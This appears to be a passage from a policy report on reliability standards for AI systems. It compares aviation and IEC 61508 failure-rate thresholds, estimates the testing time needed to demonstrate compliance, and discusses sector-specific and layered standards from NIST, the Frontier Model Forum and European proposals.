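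The Princeton researchers point to aviation, where a system must meet reliability targets that depend on how serious a failure would be. They also cite IEC 61508, a safety standard for electronic control systems that applies across many industries but still sets numerical thresholds. It defines four safety levels, and engineers choose the level according to the risk in each use. For systems in continuous operation, the lowest level allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and the highest allows fewer than one in 100 million hours.

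Copying those numbers into an AI standard would make compliance hard to prove. The earlier rule gives an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate after n trials without a failure, so showing compliance with the lowest level by testing alone would take 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a dangerous failure. The highest level would take about 34,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would cut these times to about 12 days and 34 years, but only if their failures were independent, which is unlikely for copies of one model. Engineers who work with conventional systems can also rely on strict design rules and on failure data for individual parts, but language models have no close equivalent of either.

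General-purpose models complicate the choice further, because their developers can't foresee every use. *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), from the industry-supported Frontier Model Forum, asked for separate, detailed guidance for the most advanced general-purpose systems. Such guidance would apply to a kind of technology rather than to a use. It could cover how to test a model for dangerous abilities, but a hospital would still need to know how well the model reads its own patients' records.

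NIST's AI 200-2 lets each organization design tests for its own situation. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) presents this as an alternative to "one-size-fits-all tests". These tests should produce results that are more relevant to that organization. But two hospitals that designed their own tests could not easily compare results, and a company can choose a test it will pass. The results are therefore more useful for internal decisions than as proof for a regulator.

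Tamponi and colleagues propose that general standards set the common terms and principles, while standards for each field identify the risks and suitable tests. A shared repository, to which providers could add new methods, would keep the technical advice current. Hsu and colleagues' draft reliability profile for banks resembles the proposed field standards, since it sets minimum requirements for an agent in a particular institution. NIST is also testing AI in particular fields, and a program announced in July will begin with quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*).

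The layered proposal seems the most workable, because fields can share terms more widely than thresholds. It is also slow, since each field would need enough test data and some agreement on how much failure is acceptable. In Europe, the general layer for accuracy and robustness has no public draft yet. Until the more specific standards exist, providers of hiring tools and medical devices will each have to decide what level is "appropriate" and defend that choice to the authorities.
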